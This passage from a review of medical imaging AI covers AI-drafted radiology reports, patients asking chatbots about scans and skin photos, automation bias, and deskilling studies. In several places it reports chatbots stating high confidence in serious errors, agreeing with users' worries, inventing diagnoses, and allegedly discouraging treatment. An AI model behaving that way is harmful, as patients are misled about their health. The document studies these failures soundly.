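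The radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 52.4% of the patients (about 155), compared with 36.1% (about 107) for those without. Both groups read the same X-rays, so differences between patients can't explain the gap, but differences between the two groups of radiologists might. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn a vague observation into a firm diagnosis, for example by changing "possible bilateral bronchitis" to "bilateral bronchitis".

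More confidence is an improvement only if the diagnosis is right. If the 48 or so additional patients had pneumonia, the radiologists without drafts were missing almost a third of all cases. If they did not, the drafts led to dozens of commission errors, and some patients may have received unnecessary antibiotics. The study cannot show which happened, because its standard was the signed report, whose author had seen the AI-assisted version. In the Seoul emergency department study, which did have CT scans, AIRead reported more true lung opacities than radiologists did, but also more false ones. The drafts may likewise have increased both correct and false diagnoses of pneumonia.

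The Korean Society of Thoracic Radiology's position statement, *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Drafting of Chest X-Ray Reports* (2025), supports AI-drafted reports only for health screening and only if a radiologist checks the result. Most people who attend health screening have normal X-rays, and drafts are most reliable on those. But after signing hundreds of correct drafts for normal X-rays, a radiologist has little reason to suspect the next draft.

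The newest figures come from Aidoc, an imaging software company that released results for its drafting system, First Read, on 30 November 2026. *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that the study covered more than 20,000 CT and chest X-ray cases, and that the specialists who reviewed the reports did not know which had involved First Read. *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors* (Yesil, 2026) reports that clinically significant discrepancies were 45% lower with drafts for CT and 31% lower for chest X-rays. In June, the FDA had given the chest X-ray version a "breakthrough" designation (Aidoc, 2026), which can speed up a review but is not an approval.

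A study of this size can detect much smaller differences than Northwestern's review of 800 reports, and a 45% reduction in errors would be a large benefit. That would still be a net reduction, because some of the remaining errors could be new ones from the drafts. To find out, reviewers would have to mark the errors in the drafts and count how many remain in the signed reports. Northwestern's system already stores both versions of every report.

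## Laypeople who ask a chatbot about a scan or a skin photo

Unlike a radiologist with a draft report, a patient who uploads a CT scan to a chatbot usually has no opinion to compare with the answer. Jovchevski and colleagues call reliance automation bias only when there is contrary evidence, and a scan the patient cannot read hardly counts as that. Patients can still trust the answer more than its accuracy warrants, but for them it makes more sense to ask whether they accept it, whether they have someone check it, and what they do next.

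Photographs of skin are a partial exception. Anyone can see that a mole is lopsided or has several colours, and with a little instruction most people can judge better than chance whether it looks like a melanoma.

### What people ask and what the products offer

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organisation, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the past year, 32% had used AI for health information or advice. About 19% of all adults had asked it to explain medical tests, lab results or diagnoses, 16% had asked for help deciding whether to see a doctor, and about 13% had uploaded personal medical information, such as test results or doctors' notes. KFF did not count images separately, so the share who upload scans is probably well below 13%. People who uploaded a photo of a mole may not have counted it as medical information.

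In a June Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults, 34% used chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults used them to find out what was causing symptoms, and 20% used them to understand lab results. None of the eight reasons mentioned images. In a later Pew survey, published in October, about 78% were open to AI translating medical information for patients, according to *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026).

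More than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI had reported 230 million in January, in *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which announced an earlier version. The July version lets American users connect their medical records and Apple Health data, so ChatGPT can compare a new result with earlier ones or summarise what has changed since the last appointment. OpenAI describes the product as a support for medical care and, in *Health in ChatGPT*, as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

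Neither the July announcement nor the help page lists interpreting raw scans as a feature. The marketing was less clear about this limit. Information Age's *Would you trust ChatGPT with your medical data?* reports that it showed users asking how to examine scans and lab results. ChatGPT also accepts pictures in ordinary conversations, so a patient can ask about an X-ray even if the health feature isn't meant for that.

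Elon Musk encouraged people to upload their medical data to Grok, his company's chatbot. Futurism reports that users who shared X-rays and PET scans received hallucinated diagnoses. These reports show that the problem occurs, but we can't tell how often without knowing how many people tried it.

### Explaining a report or reading the image

A patient can paste the radiologist's written report into a chatbot or upload the scan itself. A report contains findings that a trained person has already made, so the chatbot only has to explain them, whereas it has to interpret a scan on its own. The two answers may sound similar, but the evidence that chatbots can explain reports is considerably better than the evidence that they can interpret scans.

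Shin, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, tested the first task on 200 reports from a Boston hospital. They generated ten patient-style questions about each report and had GPT-4o mini, Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer them. Another model graded the answers, and its grades matched a radiologist panel's final verdict in 90.5% of a large sample. The answers were fully accurate for 98.1% of questions about what a medical term meant, but for only 82.3% of questions about how certain a diagnosis was.

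Patients often want to know more than what a term means. To design their questions, Shin and colleagues sorted 200 online posts in which people asked about their own radiology reports. The most common topics included what the words meant, how serious a finding was, and what to do about it. A chatbot that explains terms almost perfectly may therefore be weaker on the question that matters most to the patient.

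The models usually reported high confidence even when they made serious mistakes. Shin and colleagues counted 131 answers with clinically significant misinformation. Grok rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher in all of its serious errors, GPT-4o mini in 94%, and Claude in 62%. All three models are old by the standards of late 2026. No patients took part, so the study cannot show whether people would understand the explanations or act on them.

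A patient who asks a chatbot about a written report can check the answer against the report. If the chatbot mentions a tumour and the report does not, the patient can notice the difference and ask the doctor about it. Patients can't check an answer about a raw scan this way, and a model that reads the image can also make all the errors described earlier, from missed disease to invented findings.

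A patient who uploads a scan with its report, hoping for a second opinion, may get the radiologist's opinion back in simpler words, because the leading models that Restrepo and colleagues tested mostly followed the text. If the patient types in a worry instead of a report, a model that tends to agree with its users may confirm the worry.

### Skin photos with an explained diagnosis

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how laypeople respond to right and wrong AI advice about skin photographs. After studying a short guide to the signs of melanoma, 623 people without medical training judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The photographs came from a pool in which half showed melanomas, and the researchers chose them so that the AI was right on exactly ten of each participant's 12, close to its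 usual accuracy.

An image classifier made the diagnosis, and each participant saw its answer in one of four formats. The simplest showed only the answer and a confidence figure. Another added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, and a third added similar pictures with the same diagnosis. In the last format, GPT-4V, an early VLM from OpenAI, explained the answer in words. It played no part in the diagnosis and had to justify the classifier's answer even when that answer was wrong.

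| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar pictures | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The written explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. People still gained overall because the AI was right five times as often as it was wrong. If people reacted to right and wrong answers as they did in this experiment, written explanations from an AI that was right less than about 61% of the time would make them less accurate than they were alone. A chatbot may be less accurate than the experiment's classifier. The general-purpose models in Lynch's test were right on only 42% of skin lesions, although they had six options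 rather than two.

Across all four formats, accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. Participants would have scored 83.3% if they had copied the AI every time. Like the radiologists given suggested BI-RADS categories, they accepted too many wrong answers and rejected too many right ones.

In one example, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half", which describes a real warning sign from the guide. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations rarely invented such signs, but often cited ones that were only partly present or hard to see. A dermatologist would know that many harmless moles are a little uneven, but a layperson who looks at the mole again after reading that sentence may well see the asymmetry and take it as proof of melanoma.

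Poor explanations were persuasive too. Three dermatologists rated the explanations for quality. When the AI was right, people gained more from low-quality written explanations than from low-quality heat maps or similar pictures. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that laypeople found vague or generic explanations more convincing, and that those who read a written explanation were more confident in their wrong answers.

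Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have produced a confident tone. The participants also could not ask follow-up questions and had no information about the patient. They had to choose between two diagnoses, whereas at home they would mainly need to decide whether to see a doctor. The experiment took place in spring 2024, but the final version of the paper appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 4 August 2026, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

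### Did the doctors really resist?

In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues tested 153 primary care doctors with the same four formats. The doctors had to name the skin disease themselves from a photograph alone. The AI was right in about 79% of cases.

| | Laypeople | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Melanoma or harmless mole | Name the disease |
| Accuracy alone | 69.7% | 11.5% |
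| Accuracy with AI | 75.8% | 33.0% |
| Change when the AI was right | +8.6 to +13.4 points | about +27 points (implied by the other figures) |
| Change when the AI was wrong | −14.6 to −21.1 points | 2 points or less |

Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors are resilient to wrong advice, which would fit the evidence that expertise protects radiologists. But the doctors in this experiment had very little accuracy to lose. Someone who names the right disease 11.5% of the time can fall by at most 11.5 percentage points, however readily they follow the AI. The score also did not change when a doctor switched from one wrong diagnosis to the AI's wrong diagnosis.

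To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, the researchers gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students. They called participants "deferential" if they got none of the cases right where the AI was wrong, and the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among doctors. This measure has the same weakness, because at 11.5% accuracy, roughly three in four doctors who ignored the AI completely would also get none of those two or three cases right and count as deferential. The difference may therefore be partly because doctors know more skin diseases than students do.

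The share of deferential doctors was 19 percentage points higher when the AI's answer and written explanation appeared before the doctors gave a diagnosis than when the doctors answered first. Among laypeople, the average increase was 8.4 points, which could be due to chance. Someone who asks a chatbot "what is this?" usually sees its reply before reaching their own conclusion.

### Evidence from questions without images

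Three other studies show how laypeople handle medical advice, but none used images, so they can't show how people react to an answer about their own scan.

In a 2025 *NEJM AI* experiment by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 people rated written answers to medical questions and could not reliably tell AI answers from doctors' answers. Even when physicians had judged an AI answer inaccurate, participants trusted it about as much as a doctor's answer, and many were willing to follow its advice.

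Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford ran a randomised trial in which 1,298 people in Britain worked through written medical scenarios, using either a chatbot or any source they would normally use. The language models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases on their own, but people using them did so in fewer than 35%, no better than the group without them. Users often left out important details and did not always pick the right suggestion from the reply. A photograph could remove part of this problem because the user no longer has to describe the rash or mole, but they would still have to say how long it has been there and whether it has changed.

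People follow AI advice less often when they have already made up their minds. In *What's the Difference?*, Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues (2026) had 81 laypeople choose one of three diagnoses for a written case and then listen to a scripted AI recommendation. Participants changed their answer 45.7% of the time when the AI contradicted them. When it agreed, they changed their answer 1.2% of the time and became more confident. The researchers did not score any answer as correct, so these figures measure influence, not error. But they suggest that users are very unlikely to reconsider a wrong guess once a chatbot agrees with it.

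### False alarm and false reassurance

A chatbot can tell a healthy person that something is wrong, or a sick person that nothing is. These errors correspond to the commission and omission errors of clinical readers, but their consequences depend on whether the person sees a doctor. A false alarm normally leads to an appointment, where someone can correct it, while false reassurance may lead the person to cancel the appointment that would have revealed the mistake.

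Suppose 10,000 people photograph a spot on their skin and 40 of them have a melanoma. An app correctly classifies 85% of the melanomas and 85% of the harmless spots, roughly the accuracy of the classifier in Xu and colleagues' experiment.

| | Melanoma | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| App advises seeing a doctor | 34 | 1,494 | 1,528 |
| App gives the all-clear | 6 | 8,466 | 8,472 |
| Total | 40 | 9,960 | 10,000 |

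Only about one alarm in 45 is correct, and one all-clear in 1,400 is wrong. False alarms are far more common than false reassurance, but six cases of false reassurance can do more harm than all the false alarms, because an untreated melanoma can spread.

Whether the app helps depends on what these people would have done without it. If half of them would have gone to a doctor, whether or not they had a melanoma, doctors would have seen 20 of the 40 melanomas in 5,000 visits. If everyone follows the app, doctors see 34 in 1,528 visits. But people may be more likely to seek help for a melanoma, since it tends to change. If 38 of the 40 people with melanoma would have gone without the app, four fewer see a doctor when everyone follows it. An app with 85% sensitivity gets more melanomas seen only if fewer than 85% of people with melanoma would have gone to a doctor without it.

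Actual products may be less accurate than this. Tanatarova reports that researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps that analyse photos for skin cancer, and none met the benchmarks for identifying worrying lesions. A single accuracy figure cannot show whether a weak app will mainly cause false alarms or false reassurance.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the AI helped laypeople mostly by reducing false alarms. They correctly classified about 11 more of every 100 harmless moles. Half the photographs showed melanomas and overall accuracy rose by about six points, so they must have recognised only about one more of every 100 melanomas. This average doesn't show how laypeople did when the AI misclassified a melanoma as harmless, which would be the best test of false reassurance.

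Evidence of false alarms in practice is mostly anecdotal. Tanatarova interviewed a dentist, Andrew Elnazir, some of whose patients arrive worried about expensive treatment because a chatbot commented on a photo of their teeth. The chatbot may have mistaken a stain for a cavity, or a slightly uneven edge for something that needs repair. According to Columbia DBMI, false alarms can create extra work for doctors, who must find the right diagnosis and talk the patient out of the wrong one. *Third of US adults use AI for health information, survey finds* (Health Tech World, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey in which doctors were worried about patients using AI to interpret complicated results without a physician.

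False reassurance is harder to observe because the people affected may never see a clinician. *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits*, by Raynes and Maese, reports a Gallup survey from late 2025. Among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% had skipped a medical visit because of its advice. Many of those visits may have been unnecessary, and the survey did not follow up on anyone's health. Only 4% of recent users strongly trusted the accuracy of AI health information, so many of those who skipped a visit did so without strong trust in it.

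Tanatarova also describes lawsuits against OpenAI. A Florida man alleges that ChatGPT discouraged him from getting treatment before a pulmonary embolism nearly killed him, and a Seattle family alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous advice to a woman with epilepsy who was reducing her medication. Her article doesn't mention an image in either case.

### The case for asking

Many patients who ask a chatbot have no doctor available at that moment. In the KFF survey, 28% of people who had used AI for health said a major reason was that they received test results before they could discuss them with a provider. A plain explanation of the report could shorten an anxious wait for these patients. Among the same users, 19% said a major reason was that they could not afford to see a provider, and 18% said it was that they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. In the Gallup survey,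 about four in ten wanted help outside office hours, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

Chatbots may also help people ask better questions at their appointments. Raynes and Maese report that 46% of people who had used AI for health felt more confident when talking to a provider. They also report that 22% said it had helped them identify problems earlier and 19% said it had helped them avoid unnecessary tests or procedures. However, 11% of recent users believed they had received unsafe advice. These figures all reflect users' own impressions, and someone who was falsely reassured last month would probably still report having avoided an unnecessary visit.

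Xu's experiment gives more direct evidence of a benefit, because the researchers knew the right answers. Laypeople became more accurate on average, and the gap in their accuracy between light and dark skin shrank from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points. The classifier was designed to work about equally well on both, unlike some products.

In the KFF survey, 58% of people who asked AI about a physical health problem later saw a doctor or other provider. The rest include people with trivial questions, but also people with few alternatives. Among people under 30 who used AI for health questions, 38% said a major reason was that they had no regular provider or couldn't get an appointment, compared with 6% of those aged 50 and over. About one in five adults under 30 had used AI for a physical health question and not followed up with a doctor, roughly twice the share among older adults. A good answer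 could be especially valuable to someone who can't get an appointment, but that person is also less likely to have a doctor who would correct a wrong answer.

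## Whether readers lose skill when they work with AI

Practised readers who work with AI might lose some of their ability to read unaided, and trainees might never acquire it. Readers might also keep all their skill but use less of it when they have AI to help. People often call all of this deskilling, which strictly means the loss of unaided ability after a period of working with a computer aid. Each claim needs a different kind of study:

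| Claim | Study that would test it |
|---|---|
| Practised readers lose unaided ability | Test readers unaided before and after a long period with AI, alongside similar readers who work without it |
| Trainees never acquire it | Randomly assign trainees to learn with or without AI, then test all of them unaided, at once and months later |
| Readers behave differently when they have the aid | Have the same readers interpret the same images with and without it |

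The experiments with wrong advice mostly used the last design. They can show that a reader misses a cancer when AI is on, but not whether the same reader would miss it a year later with AI off. Worse unaided reading is also hard to interpret if readers still use AI on other days, because they may have lost skill or only formed a habit of searching less hard. Taking the AI away for several months helps to separate these explanations, since a habit should fade fairly quickly.

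### A drop in detection at four Polish clinics

The main evidence that experienced doctors get worse comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera while AI marks possible polyps on the live video. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the AI was installed with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI.

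The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

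The study had no comparison centres without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. The doctors' total workload may not have risen, because the screening examinations had stopped, but the mix of patients may have changed, and the reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of them. The researchers also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether any doctors rushed.

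The detection rate with AI makes it more plausible that the patients changed between the two periods. Doctors using AI in the second period had a detection rate of 25.3%, which was lower than their unaided rate in the first, although chance could explain the difference. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that AI had weakened the doctors' unaided performance, and that randomised trials may therefore exaggerate AI's benefit, because they compare it with the unaided performance of doctors it has already weakened. But the unaided rate would have fallen just as far without any change in the doctors if adenomas were about a fifth less common among the later patients.

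The drop was also uneven. The five female doctors' detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 male doctors' rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. The women's results account for about two-thirds of the missing detections. If the women had an unusually good three months before the AI was introduced, regression to the mean would explain much of the drop.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reviews the published objections and adds that other measures, such as the number of advanced adenomas found, did not fall significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. But doctors found only about 50 advanced adenomas in the first period and 40 in the second, so the study could have missed even a large fall.

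Three months is a short time to lose an ability built over decades. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and less focused without it, which is more like a change in habits than a loss of ability. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a clearer case of lost ability among accountants who had used an automated system for more than ten years. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

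### What happened after doctors stopped using AI

A Norwegian trial took the AI away again. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. They counted the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 mm across:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
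|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI, but afterwards they were not measurably better or worse than before they used it. The group's combined detection rate stayed somewhat higher in the last phase, mostly because of which doctors did the examinations. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer of the 476 colonoscopies, and the other four, most of whom had higher rates from the start, did the rest. If every doctor had kept their original rate, the group would have found polyps in about 170 examinations, close to the actual 173.

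The experienced doctors did not get significantly worse either. The odds ratio for finding a polyp after the AI was gone, compared with before, was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. That interval corresponds to a later detection rate between 23% and 31%, against a starting rate of 28.3%. A lasting loss as large as the Polish drop therefore looks unlikely, but a loss of a few percentage points remains possible.

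Both studies' findings can be correct. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear once doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors may also never have come to depend on the AI, since it did not help them find more polyps. The Norwegian trial had no group that went without AI throughout. Its inexperienced doctors were about 17 months further into the study by the last phase and might have improved more if they had never used AI.

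Results from Japan are harder to reconcile with the Polish ones. Taishi Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years as they did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it. According to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), doctors with high detection rates continued to improve in their unaided examinations, and those with low rates did not change significantly. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this reassuring. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors can improve a lot in three years for other reasons, which could hide some harm from the AI.

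### From colonoscopy to mammography

In both colonoscopy and mammography, a person searches for something small and easy to overlook, and AI software marks what it detects. Budzyń and colleagues cite one experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy with AI, and another in which detection in mammography fell when readers expected AI support. Both experiments concern how people behave with an aid rather than whether they lose skill in a lasting way.

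Unlike someone reading a mammogram, a doctor doing a colonoscopy has to steer the camera and look behind folds in the bowel, so a lower detection rate may reflect less patient searching rather than a weaker ability to recognise adenomas. Adenomas are also much more common than breast cancer, and the Polish doctors found at least one in about a quarter of their examinations. Mammogram readers therefore get far less practice at recognising disease, with or without AI.

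Loss of skill should be easier to measure in mammography than in colonoscopy. Nobody can repeat a colonoscopy just to test a doctor, but readers can interpret a fixed set of mammograms before their clinic installs AI and a similar set a year later. This would rule out differences between patients as the cause of any change in accuracy. No such study seems to have appeared yet.

The American CAD records can't show whether radiologists lost skill by using CAD. In the 2015 registry study, radiologists who worked both with and without CAD were more sensitive without it. Lost skill should have lowered their sensitivity in both conditions, so having CAD in view explains the difference at least as well as a lasting loss does. Their sensitivity without CAD was 89.6%, while the study's figures imply roughly 86% for radiologists who never used it. This is weak evidence against a large lasting loss,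 because the CAD users may have been better readers to begin with. To detect a loss, the researchers would have needed to know how well the same radiologists read before they started using CAD.

### Residents and students who learn with AI

The best evidence on learning comes from two randomised experiments with 576 medical trainees who were new to diagnosing scans. He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and Trainer?*, taught them to tell cancerous from harmless lung nodules on CT. All the trainees attended a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, then classified 30 new scans. The AI outlined each nodule and estimated the probability of cancer, and it was right on 25 of the 30 scans. Some trainees had it during the workshop and others during the first 15 scans. The researchers then compared their unaided accuracy with that of trainees who had never had AI:

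| When trainees had AI | Unaided accuracy without earlier AI | Unaided accuracy after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Workshop, with outline, probability and detailed measurements | 67.8% | 71.0% |
| Workshop, with outline and probability only | 77.8% | 82.4% |
| First 15 of the 30 scans | 77.8% | 87.7% |

The first row covers all 30 scans, and the other two cover only the last 15. In every comparison, trainees who had used AI did better when working without it than trainees who had never had it. The largest gain, about one and a half more correct answers out of 15, came from using AI while diagnosing cases. These trainees disagreed with 76% of the AI's wrong answers and only 14% of its right ones, so they had not simply copied it.

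Beginners made these gains over a short period, and He and colleagues did not test whether the gains lasted. The top scorers also won money, which gave the trainees a reason to pay attention, whereas a resident with a long list of scans to finish has a reason to accept the AI's answer and move on.

Trainees who learn from the same AI may also make more of the same mistakes, which would make a second reader less useful. He and colleagues simulated panels of three trainees who decided by majority vote. When the workshop included AI, individuals averaged 71.0% accuracy and panels 73.3%, but panels would have reached 79.7% if the trainees' errors had been unrelated. That shortfall was 6.4 points, compared with 5.1 for trainees without AI. In the second experiment, trainees who had used AI on the first 15 scans had a shortfall of only 2.6 points on the rest, half that of the group without AI.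 AI therefore seems to have made errors more alike when it was part of the teaching, but less alike when trainees used it on their own cases.

Doctors training in radiology have more skill to lose than beginners, but the studies of them are very small. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* describes a 2023 French study by Chassagnon and colleagues, in which eight residents read chest X-rays. Their sensitivity rose from 43% to 53% with AI, then returned to its original level without it, so the study showed no measurable gain or loss of skill from using the AI.

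*Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study in which 12 residents learned to classify breast ultrasound scans. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52 on average, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone. The groups were so small that one or two unusually good learners could have changed the result considerably.

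*Artificial Intelligence in Medical Education* covers two studies in which medical students trained with AI. Training on 100 cases made students better at spotting hip fractures, but training on 15 chest X-ray cases made no significant difference. The chest X-ray task was also harder, so the number of cases may not be the only reason the results differed.

Ordinary practice can also build skill, so a fair test has to compare learning with AI to the same amount of practice without it. In *Improving the diagnostic performance of inexperienced readers for thyroid nodules*, 26 readers studied 3,000 ultrasound cases by themselves, and their unaided accuracy rose from 68.0% to 71.2%. Their accuracy then rose to 75.8% with AI assistance, but that figure doesn't measure their unaided skill.

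Several studies that seem to be about training give little evidence of how residents will later read without AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling?* by Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues (2025), eight residents scored the severity of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. They made smaller errors with AI and resisted its suggestions when these were far off. In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, AI raised senior residents' sensitivity from 55.4% to 64.1%. Both results show that AI can help residents while they use it.

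### When the AI writes the answer

In He and colleagues' experiments, the AI marked a nodule and gave a probability, so the trainee still had to look at the scan and decide. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to AI that produces text people can copy. A resident who edits a vision-language model's draft report gets less practice at searching the image and putting the findings into words, because the draft already identifies and describes findings.

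Experiments with such text have so far come from other fields, and most of their results are less encouraging. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes an experiment in which high-school students practised mathematics with a chatbot. They did better while they had it, but worse afterwards than students who had never used it. A version designed as a tutor largely avoided this harm. Lenharo reports that among 52 software engineers who took a quiz after a coding task, those who had used an AI assistant scored 50% on average and the others 67%.

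The participants were learning something new, so the results apply more to residents than to experienced radiologists. The difference between the two chatbots also suggests that the harm depends on whether the AI does the learner's work. A model that drafts the report does much of that work, whereas one that asked residents for their own findings before commenting on them would be more like the tutor chatbot.

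### What educators propose

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that "there is no established solution against deskilling right now". Educators have proposed several solutions, mostly based on argument and experience.

Pesapane, who trains residents in breast imaging in Milan, wants them to form their own reading before they open the AI's output, write a line whenever they disagree with it, and learn to notice when they are reading faster. He argues that CAD failed partly because of how radiologists read alongside it, and that radiology courses still don't teach this. In her editorial on the 2026 eye-tracking study, Clauser called for "particular care" in preparing residents and young radiologists, AuntMinnie reports. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can safely delegate a task only if they understand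 it well enough to recognise when the machine is wrong.

Some indirect evidence supports having residents read an image before they see the AI's output. He et al. cite earlier research suggesting that AI help impedes learning when it comes before people have tried to understand the task. Researchers have tested how this order affects decisions, but apparently not whether residents who follow it become better readers.

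A record of disagreements between residents and an AI could show the residents where that AI tends to fail, but it would leave out cancers that both miss.

The Decoder reports that after the Polish study, experts called for regular practice without AI. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of the colonoscopies in the second period unaided, so if AI did cause their drop in detection, unaided work alone was not enough to prevent it. Practice sessions with known answers might work better, because doctors would find out what they had missed, but nobody seems to have tested whether such sessions prevent skill loss.

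According to Hall, Clauser also recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on a separate set of local images. This would reveal changes in the AI but not in the people who use it. To check themselves, residents could read a test set that includes known AI errors, like the sets in the experiments with wrong advice, and then see which errors they had accepted. No trial seems to have tested this as a teaching method.

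He and colleagues' results suggest that practice with a mostly accurate AI would not be enough to teach this. Among trainees who had AI while classifying the 30 scans, those who had also used it in the workshop rejected fewer of its correct answers (16% compared with 23%), but they rejected its answers on the five scans where it was wrong no more often than the others did (66% compared with 67%). The paper reports an improvement under a stricter definition of an AI error, but that definition counts a cancer as missed even if the AI gave it an 80% probability.

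## Interface designs tested against overreliance

Some researchers have changed what the software shows readers instead of training them to resist wrong advice. They have varied when the advice appears, how it looks, how much of it readers get and what reasons come with it. Several of their experiments used students, and few involved real patients.

### Deciding before the advice appears

In the oldest of these designs, which the FDA approved for computer-aided detection (CAD), the reader examines the image before switching on the software's marks. Psychologists call such steps cognitive forcing because people have to think about a problem before they can accept an answer.

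In *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, the psychologist Melina Kunar compared showing computer-aided detection (CAD) marks after a reader's first answer with showing them alongside the image. Twenty students without medical training judged 1,000 mammogram images each way, 100 of them with an added cancer. On the images with cancer, the simulated CAD marked the cancer in 60, only the wrong place in 20 and nothing in the other 20. It also put a false mark on a quarter of the healthy images. In a separate experiment, 20 students could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer.

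| Design | Cancers missed with marks from the start | Cancers missed with this design | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks always appear after a first answer | 29% | 21% | No clear difference |
| Marks appear only if the student asks | 26% | 32% | 30% from the start, 17% on request |

Answering before seeing the marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) reduced misses by 8 percentage points, but the gain came from cancers where CAD had marked the wrong place. The order made no clear difference when CAD had made no mark. When the mark was correct, students who had answered first missed more cancers (11% compared with 6%), perhaps because some stuck to their first answer.

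Even the gain on wrongly marked cancers is doubtful. Kunar suspects that students who had seen no cancer at first trusted the mark and changed their answer to "present". The experiment scored that as correct, although the mark was not on the cancer. The students spent about half a second on the second look, against 1.25 seconds on the first, so they can hardly have searched the image again.

Readers may take less care over their first look at an image when they expect marks from computer-aided detection (CAD) to follow. An eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues, which Kunar cites, supports this concern. People covered less of the image on their first look when CAD was coming than when it wasn't. Kunar takes her own results as evidence against this "safety net" problem, but her students had CAD in both conditions, so she could not compare their first look with ordinary unaided reading.

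Two other experiments suggest that people who have to commit to an answer before seeing advice rely less on both good and bad advice. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists read animal X-rays in *Who Goes First?*. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested several forms of cognitive forcing in *To Trust or to Think*, with laypeople judging the nutrients in meals. These designs reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A hospital could therefore have trouble persuading its radiologists to keep using them.

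The safety-net alert in Germany's PRAIM study was a version of this design in routine screening. It could flag a cancer the radiologist had missed without influencing the first look. But the study's results combine the alert's effect with that of the "normal" tags, which radiologists saw before their first look.

### Marks on request

*Computer-aided Detection of Masses at Mammography* (Hupse, Samulski and colleagues, 2013) tested an interface that gave readers more control over when they saw the software's marks. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 examinations twice. In one round, they recorded their findings and then saw all the marks. In the other, they clicked on spots that looked worrying, and the software showed an outline and a suspicion score only if it had found something there.

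Readers found 73 of the 80 cancers when they could request computer marks and 67 when they looked first and then saw every mark, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts*. A measure of how well readers located cancers while keeping false alarms low rose from 0.57 unaided to 0.62 with marks on request. It did not change when readers looked first and then saw every mark, although Kunar's students benefited from that design.

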